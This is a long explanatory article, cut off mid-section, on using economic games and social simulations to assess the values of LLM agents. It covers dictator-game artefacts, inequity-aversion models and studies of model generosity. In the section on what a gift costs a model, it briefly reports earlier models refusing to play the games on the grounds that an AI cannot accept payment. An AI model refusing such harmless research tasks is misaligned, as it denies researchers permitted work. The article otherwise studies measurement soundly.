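# Economic games and social simulations as tests of the values of AI agents

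## Values, behaviour and the two kinds of test

Researchers use economic games and social simulations to study how AI agents treat others. An economic game is an experiment in which players' choices determine their payoffs under stated rules, and psychologists have run such games with people since the 1950s. A social simulation places several agents in an environment for many steps, and each action changes the situation they face next. The agents are mostly LLM agents, which are large language models that a program runs in a loop so that they can observe, act and, often, remember. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) gave a practical reason for such tests in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. People may come to rely on language models in negotiations and conflicts, so developers should know how a model tends to behave in those settings before they deploy it.

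Suppose an experimenter gives an agent $10 to divide with a stranger who has no say in the split. The agent gives the stranger $5, as models often do. In another test, the same agent fishes a lake with four others. The fish left at the end of each month breed, so the lake can feed all five agents indefinitely if they hold back. The agent takes more than its sustainable share every month, and the stock collapses.

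The agent might have split the $10 equally out of concern for the stranger, because it follows a rule about dividing windfalls, or because it was imitating a well-known experiment. It might have overfished out of greed, but also because it misjudged how fast fish breed or expected the other four to strip the lake anyway. The two results are therefore not enough to conclude that the agent is fair with money and greedy with fish, or that the fishing revealed greed that the equal split had hidden. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits the economist John Horton's 2023 work with raising the general question of what an LLM's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

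### Acts, dispositions and values

An act is one choice in one situation, such as giving the stranger $5. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation. An agent that divides the money equally in 95 dictator games out of 100, with varying sums and recipients, has a disposition to split windfalls. A value is a stable weighting of outcomes that guides choices across different kinds of situation. If the agent gives other people's losses about as much weight as its own gains, that should affect how it fishes as well as how it divides money.

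Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Taking ten fish is modest when the lake is full but ruinous when it is nearly empty, so we can't tell which policy an agent follows from the size of its catch alone. They also treated cooperativeness as a matter of degree. The experimenter picks a measurable quantity, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and sets two thresholds for it. A policy counts as cooperative if it falls below one threshold and as defection if it rises above the other.

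An agent can have a disposition to share without placing any value on the other party's welfare. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe a model from economics in which a player's utility is the material payoff minus a penalty for falling short of a social norm. For a $10 division with a norm of equal shares, the model becomes

u = (10 − g) − γ(5 − g)²

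for any gift g below $5, where γ is the strength of the player's desire to follow the norm. Utility is highest at g = 5 − 1/(2γ), so a player with γ = 5 gives $4.90. Nothing in the formula refers to the recipient's welfare. At a lake where nobody has established a norm about catches, the penalty disappears and only the material payoff remains. This player would divide money almost equally and then overfish, and there would be no inconsistency in it.

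Conversely, a player might keep all $10 and still protect the lake. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for experimenters, lists several social motives that can drive a player, among them maximising one's own outcome, maximising the other's, minimising the difference between the two and maximising their sum. A player who cares only about the sum has no reason to prefer any division of the money, because every division adds up to $10. A player who wanted to maximise the stranger's outcome would give everything, and only one who wanted to minimise the difference would have a clear reason to give exactly half.

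"Value" here means a regularity in behaviour. An agent values equality if its choices favour equality across many situations and an observer can use that pattern to predict new choices. This definition does not require the agent to feel or want anything, or to be conscious.

### Prosocial behaviour and altruism

Psychologists disagree about what "prosocial" means and often do not define it. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, checked 273 articles on the subject from four psychology journals and found a relevant definition in only 70. The main disagreement is over intention. Someone who prays in private for a sick friend behaves prosocially if a good intention is enough, but not if the friend has to benefit. Pfattheicher and colleagues also describe an employee who flatters a superior to win a promotion. The superior enjoys the compliment, so the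 act is prosocial on either view, but it is not altruistic if altruism requires the other person's welfare to be the ultimate goal.

It is practical to define prosocial behaviour in AI agents as action that benefits others, whatever its motive, because an experimenter can check the benefit in the record of payoffs. Altruism is narrower, since the agent must also accept a cost to itself without expecting a return. Motives are similarly hard to establish in research on animal behaviour. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, most authors in that field describe both kinds of act purely by their costs and benefits.

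Thielmann and colleagues count real money among the advantages of games with people, because a player must give something up to look generous. But an LLM agent usually has no use for the $5 and never receives it. Although giving money away lowers the agent's payoff in the game, it is doubtful whether the agent sacrifices anything else.

### The rules of five basic games

Five games recur in research on AI agents.

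- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player. The second player cannot respond, so the division stands.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if the responder refuses, both get nothing.
- In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a second player, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The second player then decides how much of the enlarged amount to send back.
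- In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a private sum to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number greater than one but smaller than the size of the group, and divides it equally among all members whatever they paid in.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, less again from mutual defection, and least by cooperating with a defector.

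Thielmann and colleagues illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (7 rather than 5) or defects (3 rather than 1), yet two defectors get only 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. The public goods game creates the same tension in a group. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, used a four-player version in which each player receives half of the total contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group as a whole.

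The rules show what a player who cared only about money would do if everyone else were the same. That player would give nothing as dictator, pay nothing into the pot, and defect. This benchmark is much of the appeal of these games. When a player departs from it, Thielmann and colleagues see two possible explanations: the player cares about others' outcomes, or the player has failed to act on its own preferences. Behaviour that looks selfish is also ambiguous, since the overfishing agent may be selfish or may have made a mistake.

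### What separates a static game from a dynamic simulation

A static game is an economic game played once, with a fixed set of choices and no later consequences. A dynamic simulation is a multi-step environment in which agents' actions change the situation they and others face next. The $10 game and the lake simulation differ in at least six ways, though the labels suggest only one, and an experimenter could vary most of the six separately.

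The number of rounds matters because in a repeated game, a player's choice can affect how the other player acts later. As Chan and colleagues point out, defection is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not necessarily in one that repeats without end. When they commissioned written scenarios for testing language models, they asked the writers to explain why the two parties would meet only once or why they would meet again. If a scenario omits this, the model has to guess whether the parties will meet again.

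A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the surrounding program supplies a record. Without that record, an agent that plays fifty rounds of a game is playing fifty separate one-shot games.

Tests differ in whether, and how often, other agents can respond. The recipient in a dictator game cannot respond, the responder in an ultimatum game can respond once, and the other four agents at the lake can adjust their catch every month. The number of other agents also matters. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) argues that most game studies of LLMs involve pairs or groups too small for social norms to form, and uses a simulation with more than 200 agents.

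The action space is the set of things an agent can do. In the dictator game, the dictator names an amount. Agents in the simulations of Leibo and colleagues had only eight basic actions, such as stepping forward or turning, but an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so "cooperating" meant a long pattern of small moves. An agent that acts by writing free text has no fixed list of actions. If the experimenter allows communication, agents can also make promises and threats, and can break their promises.

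Finally, actions may change later options. In the commons dilemma that Thielmann and colleagues describe, the experimenter multiplies whatever the group has left in a shared pool by a growth rate to set the pool for the next round, so heavy taking at the start leaves everyone less to choose from later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the payoff table is the same in every round, however badly the players have behaved. An environment where actions can change later options is formally called a Markov game. It has a set of states and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. A static game, with its single payoff table, is the special case with only one state. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) emphasises that selfish acts bring immediate gains, while the harm to the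 group develops over a longer period. An agent can therefore do badly in a commons dilemma because it lacks foresight, which a dictator game does not require.

| | One-shot game | Repeated game | Fixed-rule simulation | Open-ended society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Several, all alike | Many steps | Many steps, often with no natural end |
| Memory | Not needed | Earlier choices, if the program supplies them | Recent events or a running record | Usually a long-term store of events and relationships |
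| Others who respond | None, or one reply | Yes, in later rounds | Yes, throughout | Yes, often many, with ties of their own |
| Action space | An amount or a short menu | The same menu each round | A fixed set of actions, combined over time | Very large, often free text |
| Communication | Usually none | Optional | As the designer allows | Usually central |
| Actions change later options | No | No, though partners may change their conduct | Yes, by a stated rule | Yes, partly in ways nobody specified |

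Moving from an economic game to a social simulation can change every row of the table at once. If an agent shares in a one-shot game but overfishes in a simulation, the two results do not show which of these changes caused the difference in behaviour.

Leibo and colleagues showed that the environment alone can change how agents behave. Their agents were simple learners, not language models, and each learned to maximise only its own reward. In the game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that removed the rival for a while. The agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce, and mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful. A researcher who saw only the plentiful version might have credited them with goodwill, although their goal was the same in both. Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, and reduced both games to a single choice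 between a cooperative and a defecting policy. Both reduced games were prisoner's dilemmas. Yet one factor encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack, a difference that the payoff table of a static game cannot represent.

### Reliability, construct validity and predictive validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, supplies three standards for judging either kind of test.

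Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. A dictator game is unreliable if an agent gives $5 to "a stranger" and $1 to "another participant" in otherwise identical prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes stability across repeats of the same test from consistency across prompts with the same meaning. An LLM can give stable answers when a prompt is repeated but change them when it is reworded.

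Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its designers claim. A dictator game lacks it as a test of altruism if the agent gives half only because it recognises a famous experiment. A test can also lack validity because its written scenarios don't have the structure of the intended game. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a language model check scenarios for this, and the false positive rate for the prisoner's dilemma reached 0.85, which means that judges could pass most of the scenarios that were not prisoner's dilemmas. A model's "defection" in such a scenario would be very weak evidence about its values.

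Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour in another setting. The $10 division has it if agents that give more money also take fewer fish. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that LLMs' scores on personality and attitude questionnaires frequently fail to predict what the models do in interactive tasks, which is some reason for caution about games too. Even if the dictator game measured an agent's concern for others correctly, it could fail to predict how much the agent fishes, because the agent might empty the lake after misjudging the breeding rate.

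Reliability is the easiest of the three to establish, but also the easiest to overrate. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard rule that high validity requires high reliability but is not guaranteed by it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) explains that this matters for LLMs because a response bias, like a real trait, can produce robust differences between models and high reliability estimates. For example, a model that always picked the middle of a numerical range would give $5 out of $10 every time. An experimenter could detect this bias by allowing gifts only from $0 to $6, where the middle is $3 but an equal split is still $5.

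## What giving in a dictator game shows

Researchers commonly interpret the size of a gift in the dictator game as a measure of altruism, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. Concluding that an agent is altruistic because it gave $5 requires four assumptions.

- The money matters to the dictator, so giving it away is a sacrifice.
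- The dictator gains nothing by giving, whether a returned favour or a better reputation.
- The size of the gift does not depend on details of presentation that leave the payoffs as they were.
- The dictator is not merely following a norm about sharing, or doing what the experimenter seems to want.

Experiments with people have cast doubt on most of these. Some of the same doubts apply to language models, with the added problem that it is unclear what $5 is worth to a model.

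### How much people give

*Dictator Games* (Engel, 2010) pooled the results of 616 experiments, in which people gave away 28.3% of the sum on average. Few individual dictators give about that much. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) collected instructions from 108 experiments in 12 countries, along with the full distribution of gifts for 41 of the standard games. In those 41 games, 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half, and 8.5% gave everything.

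The first dictator game in economics used imaginary money. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) recounts that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students in 1986 to imagine dividing $20 with another student, either equally or $18 to $2. Three-quarters chose the equal split. Forsythe and colleagues later used real money and let dictators choose other amounts, and the average gift was about 20% of the sum. Because they changed both the money and the available choices, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the money. The difference is still a reason to be careful when interpreting how much language models give, since they nearly always play for imaginary money.

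### What happens when dictators can take

List recruited students at the University of Maryland in 2005. In his baseline game, both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player. Of 24 dictators, 17 gave something, and the mean gift was $1.33. List then added the option to take $1 from the other player, and only 16 of 46 dictators gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, five of 50 gave something, and the median dictator took $4.50.

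This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the baseline gifts expressed a concern for the other player's payoff. A dictator who gives $1 prefers that to giving nothing, and both options are still available after List adds the option to take. In the standard models of social preferences, such a dictator would also rather give nothing than take $1, so none of the givers should have stopped giving.

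Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reported a similar reversal in a game where dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. He argued that giving may be an artefact of experimentation. Engel's meta-study had found no statistically significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, attributed this to how Engel had coded the experiments. Their replication found an effect that was statistically significant and large enough to matter economically, and it reproduced Engel's other results.

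List's explanation is that dictators infer from their options what others expect of them. In the standard game, keeping everything is the most selfish option, and an experimenter who has just handed over the money is asking whether the dictator would like to share it. When taking is also possible, a dictator can leave the other player's money alone and still look decent.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, measured these expectations in a game with 288 students in Brno, with €15 for each dictator and €5 for each recipient. When taking was allowed, the share of dictators who gave something fell from 64% to 42%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. With the option to take, the average answer changed from a gift of about €1 to a loss of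 about €0.70, a highly significant difference. The option therefore changed the dictators' idea of what was normal, as List's account predicts, though the experiment does not prove that the new expectations caused the drop in giving.

In another version, recipients first chose whether to enter the game, and the share of givers fell only from 50% to 43% when taking was allowed. Abraham and Krčál suggest that this version may be a steadier measure of altruism because it is closer to real situations in which someone asks for help. But the fall was not significantly smaller than in the standard game, so a larger experiment is needed to test their suggestion.

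What dictators do also depends on where the money comes from. In List's last treatment, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. Dictators could again take up to $5. Of the 47 dictators, 31 neither gave nor took, 13 took, and three gave. Respect for earned property seems to explain this better than a change in how much dictators cared about the recipient.

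Changing a single verb in the instructions can change how often people choose the altruistic option. *The power of moral words* (2019) used an all-or-nothing dictator game and varied only the verb for the dictator's action, testing six in all. Capraro and colleagues report that 5% of dictators chose the altruistic option when the choice was whether to "boost" the other player, and 29% when it was whether to "steal", although the payoffs were the same. If the game measured how much people value others' welfare, a change of verb should not produce a nearly sixfold difference. The difference makes sense if the verb affects which norm people think applies.

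### When nobody is watching

People may also give to look good. Experimenters try to rule this out with a double-blind procedure, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter can link a gift to a particular dictator. In *Giving Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) compared a standard double-blind game with one where the recipients were not told where the money came from and did not know they were in an experiment. Their findings suggest that people who give under these conditions are purely internally motivated.

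A field experiment by Winking and Mizer seems to contradict this. They arranged a dictator game among people who did not know they were in an experiment, and found no altruistic giving. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a commentary on the study, concludes that all giving in the laboratory may come from people knowing they are in an experiment. It also warns against relying too heavily on one study of one population.

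The two results may be compatible. Koch and Normann hid the experiment from the recipients, while Winking and Mizer hid it from the dictators. A dictator who knows that a researcher set up the choice can feel internal pressure to share even if nobody will learn what they did.

Some people who share would rather not face the choice. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of such experiments, describes one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could leave before the game began and still receive the most money they could have earned by playing. Some people who gave when they had to play left when they had the option. Suppose such a person would give $3 out of $10 if they had to play. If they leave, they keep $10 and the recipient gets nothing, the same outcome as playing and refusing to share. A wish for the recipient to have the $3 can't explain their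 gift. They apparently disliked refusing, and leaving let them avoid it.

List points out that many of his dictators avoided the most selfish option in every version of the game, so these results don't show that people are purely selfish. But the gift in any one version is a poor measure of how much the giver cares about the recipient.

### What an equal split implies about preferences

Suppose that all four assumptions hold. How much could we then learn from a gift of $5? Economists often answer such questions with a model of inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. If x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's, utility is

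u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead. Neither weight is negative in the standard model, and β is less than 1.

A dictator who gives away g dollars out of $10 keeps 10 − g. For gifts of up to $5, the dictator is ahead by 10 − 2g, so

u = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each extra dollar the dictator gives changes their utility by 2β − 1. The dictator therefore keeps everything if β is below 1/2 and gives $5 if β is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every gift from $0 to $5 is equally good. With β = 0.4, keeping everything has a utility of 6 and an equal split has a utility of 5. With β = 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 4, while an equal split still has a utility of 5.

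An equal split therefore shows only that β is at least 1/2. A dictator with β = 0.51 and one with β = 0.95 both give $5, though the second would accept a much larger loss to avoid being ahead.

Beyond $5 the dictator is behind by 2g − 10, and utility becomes

u = (10 − g) − α(2g − 10) = 10(1 + α) − (1 + 2α)g

For any α of zero or more, the dictator's utility falls with every dollar given beyond half. A gift of $7 leaves the dictator with $3 and a utility of 3 − 4α, which is at most 3, compared with 5 for an equal split. The dictator would prefer this gift to an equal split only if α were below −1/2, which would mean enjoying having less than the recipient. Standard values of α and β therefore can't explain giving away more than half.

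Changing the price of giving makes the game more informative. If each dollar given reaches the recipient as m dollars, an inequity-averse dictator equalises the payoffs when β is above 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 0.8 when a dollar shrinks to 25 cents and 0.2 when it grows to $4. An experimenter can thus narrow down β by running the game at several prices. The prices also separate motives that look alike in the ordinary game:

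| Dictator's rule | Each $1 given becomes $0.25 | Each $1 stays $1 | Each $1 becomes $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | gives $0 | gives $0 | gives $0 |
| Equalise the payoffs | gives $8 | gives $5 | gives $2 |
| Maximise the total | gives $0 | any gift will do | gives $10 |
| Hand over half | gives $5 | gives $5 | gives $5 |

A language model that gives $5 in the ordinary game could be following any of the last three rules, of which only the first two concern payoffs.

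A parameter fitted to one set of choices may also fail to predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from separate elicitation questions and used them to predict the final round of several games, where no later decisions could affect the choice. For two models, Muse and Qwen, the estimates implied a fairly balanced allocation in a public goods game, but the models made choices that gave themselves high payoffs and their partners low ones.

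### Eight models and ten wordings

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's gift depends on the details of the prompt. They tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the game by hand and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting.

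The default setting was a sum of $10 and a system prompt telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. (A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the task.) Einwiller and colleagues then varied one element at a time, with eight versions of each:

- The system prompt was empty, very short, or a longer one from a real product (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok or Gemini).
- The amounts ranged from small to large and included numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places.
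- The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

Most models tended towards a 50/50 split, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't split evenly, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the sum. Qwen was the exception and kept more for itself more often than the others did. People keep over two-thirds on average.

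DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split in every setting. Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were much more erratic. Slight rewordings sharply changed how much Gemini gave, and it became more generous as the amount increased, whereas people tend to become less generous. It also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so the difference can't be explained by how Gemini weighs its own payoff against the other player's.

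Short system prompts made little difference to how much most models gave. DeepSeek's longer prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had little effect. Einwiller and colleagues are not quite consistent about Llama, since they also list it among the models whose splits did not change significantly with the system prompt.

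The researchers also analysed the language of the models' answers. DeepSeek used words such as "because" and "therefore" more often when explaining fair splits than when explaining uneven ones. GPT and most of the other models offered little justification. Even when a model gives reasons, they are weak evidence of its motives, because it can argue fluently for a split it reached in some other way.

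The study has an important weakness in how it recorded the choices. Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given, and nobody else judged the answers. If a model mixed up the two players, an equal split would still be recorded correctly, but a dictator who kept $7 would appear to have given it away. The finding that models often gave more than half is therefore more vulnerable to this error than the finding that they centred on half. Einwiller and colleagues left out a panel of judges to keep the first version of the method simple, and they do not report a human check that would show how common such mistakes were.

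The models are also old by now, and several were small when they came out, so newer ones may behave quite differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across other economic games. Because models can differ this much, the average of eight models from 2025 does not reliably predict the behavior of any particular model in 2026.

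More recent studies only partly fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave away an average of 46.4% under a neutral prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran dictator games with sums from $5 to $15 and several equivalent wordings. Models that reason before answering gave more after the researchers induced sadness in them by either of two methods, while other models responded less consistently.

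*Fair Like Us?* (2026) includes a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but uses a different task. Models and people learned how others valued their bundles of goods and could choose someone to swap with. Most of the models never made a selfless swap, though a substantial fraction of people did. The models preferred swaps that benefited both sides, and three of them (Phi-4-14B and two versions of Gemini 2.5) made selfish swaps more often than people did. So a model that usually splits money equally may still be unwilling to lose out to benefit someone else.

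### Why a model might give half

The prompt may suggest an equal split. One of Einwiller and colleagues' templates told the model to assume it had a sum of money and to decide how to distribute it between itself and a participant. "Distribute" implies that both should receive something. The template didn't specify where the money came from, whether the participant had any, or whether the participant could respond. A template in *Sparks of Rationality* instead told the model that it could give any whole number of dollars and would keep the rest, which makes keeping the money the default. Verbs and ownership affect how much people give, so the same model could easily give different amounts in response to two such prompts.

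The answer format also matters. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game and several other economic games on four models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. When they replaced open answers with a list of options, the models' choices changed significantly in about half the cases.

A second possibility is that models tend to give generous answers no matter whose choice they are describing. When Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how people would behave in the standard dictator game, its predictions averaged 42.4% of the sum, while people in those experiments gave an average of 30.6%. It predicted that 21.6% of people would give away everything, but only 8.5% did. Capraro and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, may have contributed to this optimism, but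 they add that the cause is hard to establish from outside. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports a similar bias in survey answers that models gave on behalf of assigned personas. If a model exaggerates generosity even when describing other people, its own equal split may come from the same tendency.

For a model, this is the counterpart of pleasing the experimenter. A person in a laboratory guesses what the researcher would approve of. A model needs no such guess if its training has already rewarded the kind of answer that people approve of. The option to take would be a useful check here. A model that gives half when it can only give, and then takes money when the prompt allows it, would be reacting to the menu as List's students did. A model that still gave half would at least have a more stable disposition, though this could still be a fixed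 rule about sharing. (A model may also recognise List's experiment, a problem that applies to most well-known games.)

The assumption that the dictator has nothing to gain looks safer for models, since a prompt with one decision has no later rounds, but it holds only if nobody uses the agent's choices to decide how to treat it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) explored a version where that condition fails. Each player is a written strategy, and the dictator can read the recipient's strategy before choosing to share equally or take everything. Every strategy plays both roles against all the others. With $60 at stake and a utility that rises more slowly as a player gets richer, the utility gained from being shared with once offsets the utility lost by sharing about five times.

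Among nine strategies, the winner shared only with recipients that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each strategy implied in each pairing, so the results reflect the strategies, not the model's own preferences. They show that equal sharing can serve an agent's interests once others can inspect how it decides. Companies can read an agent's system prompt and test the agent before deploying it, and other agents may be able to do something similar. An agent that took this into account could share in a one-shot game without caring about the recipient.

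### What a gift costs a model

In experiments with people, the researcher pays participants in something they want more of, a principle economists call induced value. The researcher can then say what each choice costs, since a student who gives away $5 goes home with $5 less. Wang and colleagues list induced value among the basic principles of experimental economics, but studies of language models have no settled substitute for it. Of twelve published studies they reviewed, four described an imaginary payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In earlier work, some models had refused to play on the grounds that an AI model cannot accept payment.

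Consistent choices might be a sign that a model takes the payoffs seriously. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by having four models divide 100 points between themselves and another player in 25 rounds, each with different exchange rates from points to payoffs. They calculated an index that equals 1 when all of a player's choices fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. The models scored between 0.968 and 0.999, while human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967.

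So the models treated the stated payoffs very consistently, but that does not make the payoffs valuable to them. A person can play Monopoly with perfect consistency and not mind losing the paper money. Giving half of it to another player would then not be a sacrifice.

When a model gives money away in a dictator game, its loss could be a lower score in the game. That loss exists by definition, and accepting it shows how the model trades one number against another. The loss could also be one that an imagined person would suffer, if the model is working out what someone with $10 would do. It is then a separate question whether the generosity belongs to the model or to a character.

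Giving could also set back something that the agent is working towards outside the game. Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 calls to a paid tool, and another agent asks for half of them. If the agent's record shows that it completes 20 tasks with 1,000 calls and only 12 with 500, it will probably complete eight fewer tasks if it shares. This loss is real and an observer can measure it, though it doesn't show whether the agent minds. The simple learning agents in the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues faced losses of this kind, since they had learned to maximise the apples they collected, but a language model that divides an imaginary $10 does not.

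If a model loses nothing by giving, its gift does not establish that it is altruistic. The gift may still show which split the model would recommend or treat as normal, which matters if people ask it to divide real money on their behalf. In that role, too, the model would lose nothing by giving.

### What the game is good for

The dictator game has advantages over more realistic tests. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead or guess how others will act, so keeping everything is less likely to be a mistake than overfishing in a fishery simulation. Researchers can also measure the result to the cent and compare it with the selfish choice of giving nothing or with decades of human data.

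The dictator game is also easier to run with models than with people. Abraham and Krčál needed sessions over five months and 288 paid students to obtain between 33 and 38 dictators per treatment. Einwiller and colleagues could collect up to 100 answers from a model in each setting without recruiting anyone. But these answers are repeated draws from one model under ten wordings, not the answers of 100 people, so running each wording 1,000 times would reveal little about an eleventh. It is usually better to use the extra runs to test new wordings, prices and sets of options.

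Researchers can give a model the same choice twice, changing a single word and leaving it no memory of the first time, which they can't do with a person. They found the difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" this way. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to act as either a generous or a selfish decision-maker and kept the rest of the prompt the same. It gave away 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features, to find the features that differed most between the two conditions.

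Changing these features changed how much the model gave. When Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but gave one group of about 330 features the values they had under the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a random group of the same size lowered it by 0.6 points. They then combined the differences between the two prompts into a single adjustment that they could apply under a neutral prompt, and tried it in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% with it in the generous direction, and 2.8% with it in the selfish direction. The adjustment had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it was not simply raising or lowering any number the model produced.

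This is evidence that the model's gifts depend partly on internal processes that also operate in other games. It is less clear what those processes represent, because Zhang and colleagues found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish. The features might encode concern for others or how a generous character behaves. Without any adjustment, the same model gave away 46.4% as a dictator but invested only 16.4% in the trust game. If it had simply preferred that the other player have more money, it would have had more reason to send money in the trust game, where the amount sent multiplies.

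## Fairness, strategy and reciprocity in ultimatum and repeated games

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot respond to what the dictator gives. In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer more. In a repeated game, a player who defects in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. Players in ultimatum and repeated games may therefore be fair or cooperative out of concern for each other, strategic self-interest, or both.

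### Why an equal offer can be selfish

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide and believes that the responder will certainly accept $5, will accept $4 with probability 0.8, and will accept $3 with probability 0.5. If the proposer cares only about money, the expected earnings are:

- $5 × 1 = $5.00 from offering $5
- $6 × 0.8 = $4.80 from offering $4
- $7 × 0.5 = $3.50 from offering $3

The selfish proposer offers $5, just as someone who wanted equality would.

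The offer is even less informative than a dictator's equal split, which shows that β, the weight on being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's model, is at least 1/2. A proposer with the beliefs above gets an expected utility of 0.8(6 − 2β), or at most 4.8, from offering $4, and a utility of 5 from an equal split. The proposer therefore offers $5 whether β is 0 or 0.95.

A proposer's offer depends on their beliefs about the responder as well as their values. If the chance that the responder accepts $4 were 0.9, the selfish proposer would expect $5.40 from that offer and would choose it. If an agent lowered its offers from $5 to $4 only because it had become more optimistic about responders, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had become less fair. Experimenters can reduce this risk by asking the agent how likely the responder is to accept each offer.

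### Comparing offers with gifts

People typically offer around 40% in the ultimatum game, usually more than they give as dictators. The usual explanation, given in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), is that proposers anticipate that a responder may reject an unfair offer. If an agent gives $2 as a dictator and offers $4 as a proposer, the extra $2 is its response to the threat of rejection. The first $2 needs another explanation, though that may just be a norm or a wish to please the experimenter.

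Comparing an agent's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games isolates the effect of the threat of rejection only if the games are otherwise the same. The wording has to match, and the agent must not apply one norm to gifts and another to bargaining. The comparison also reveals little about an agent that already gives half as a dictator, as many models do. Such an agent has no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, so equal offers in the two games don't show that it ignored the threat.

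A negative gap, where the agent offers less in the ultimatum game than it gives in the dictator game, is harder to explain. An agent that would give $5 when the other player has no say should not offer less when a rejection would leave it with nothing. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of inequality predicts this, so the agent has probably misunderstood one of the games or responded to a difference in wording.

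### What a rejection adds

A responder who refuses $2 gives up $2 to prevent the proposer from getting $8. In a game played once with a stranger, the responder gains no money by refusing, so the refusal can't be a strategy for earning more.

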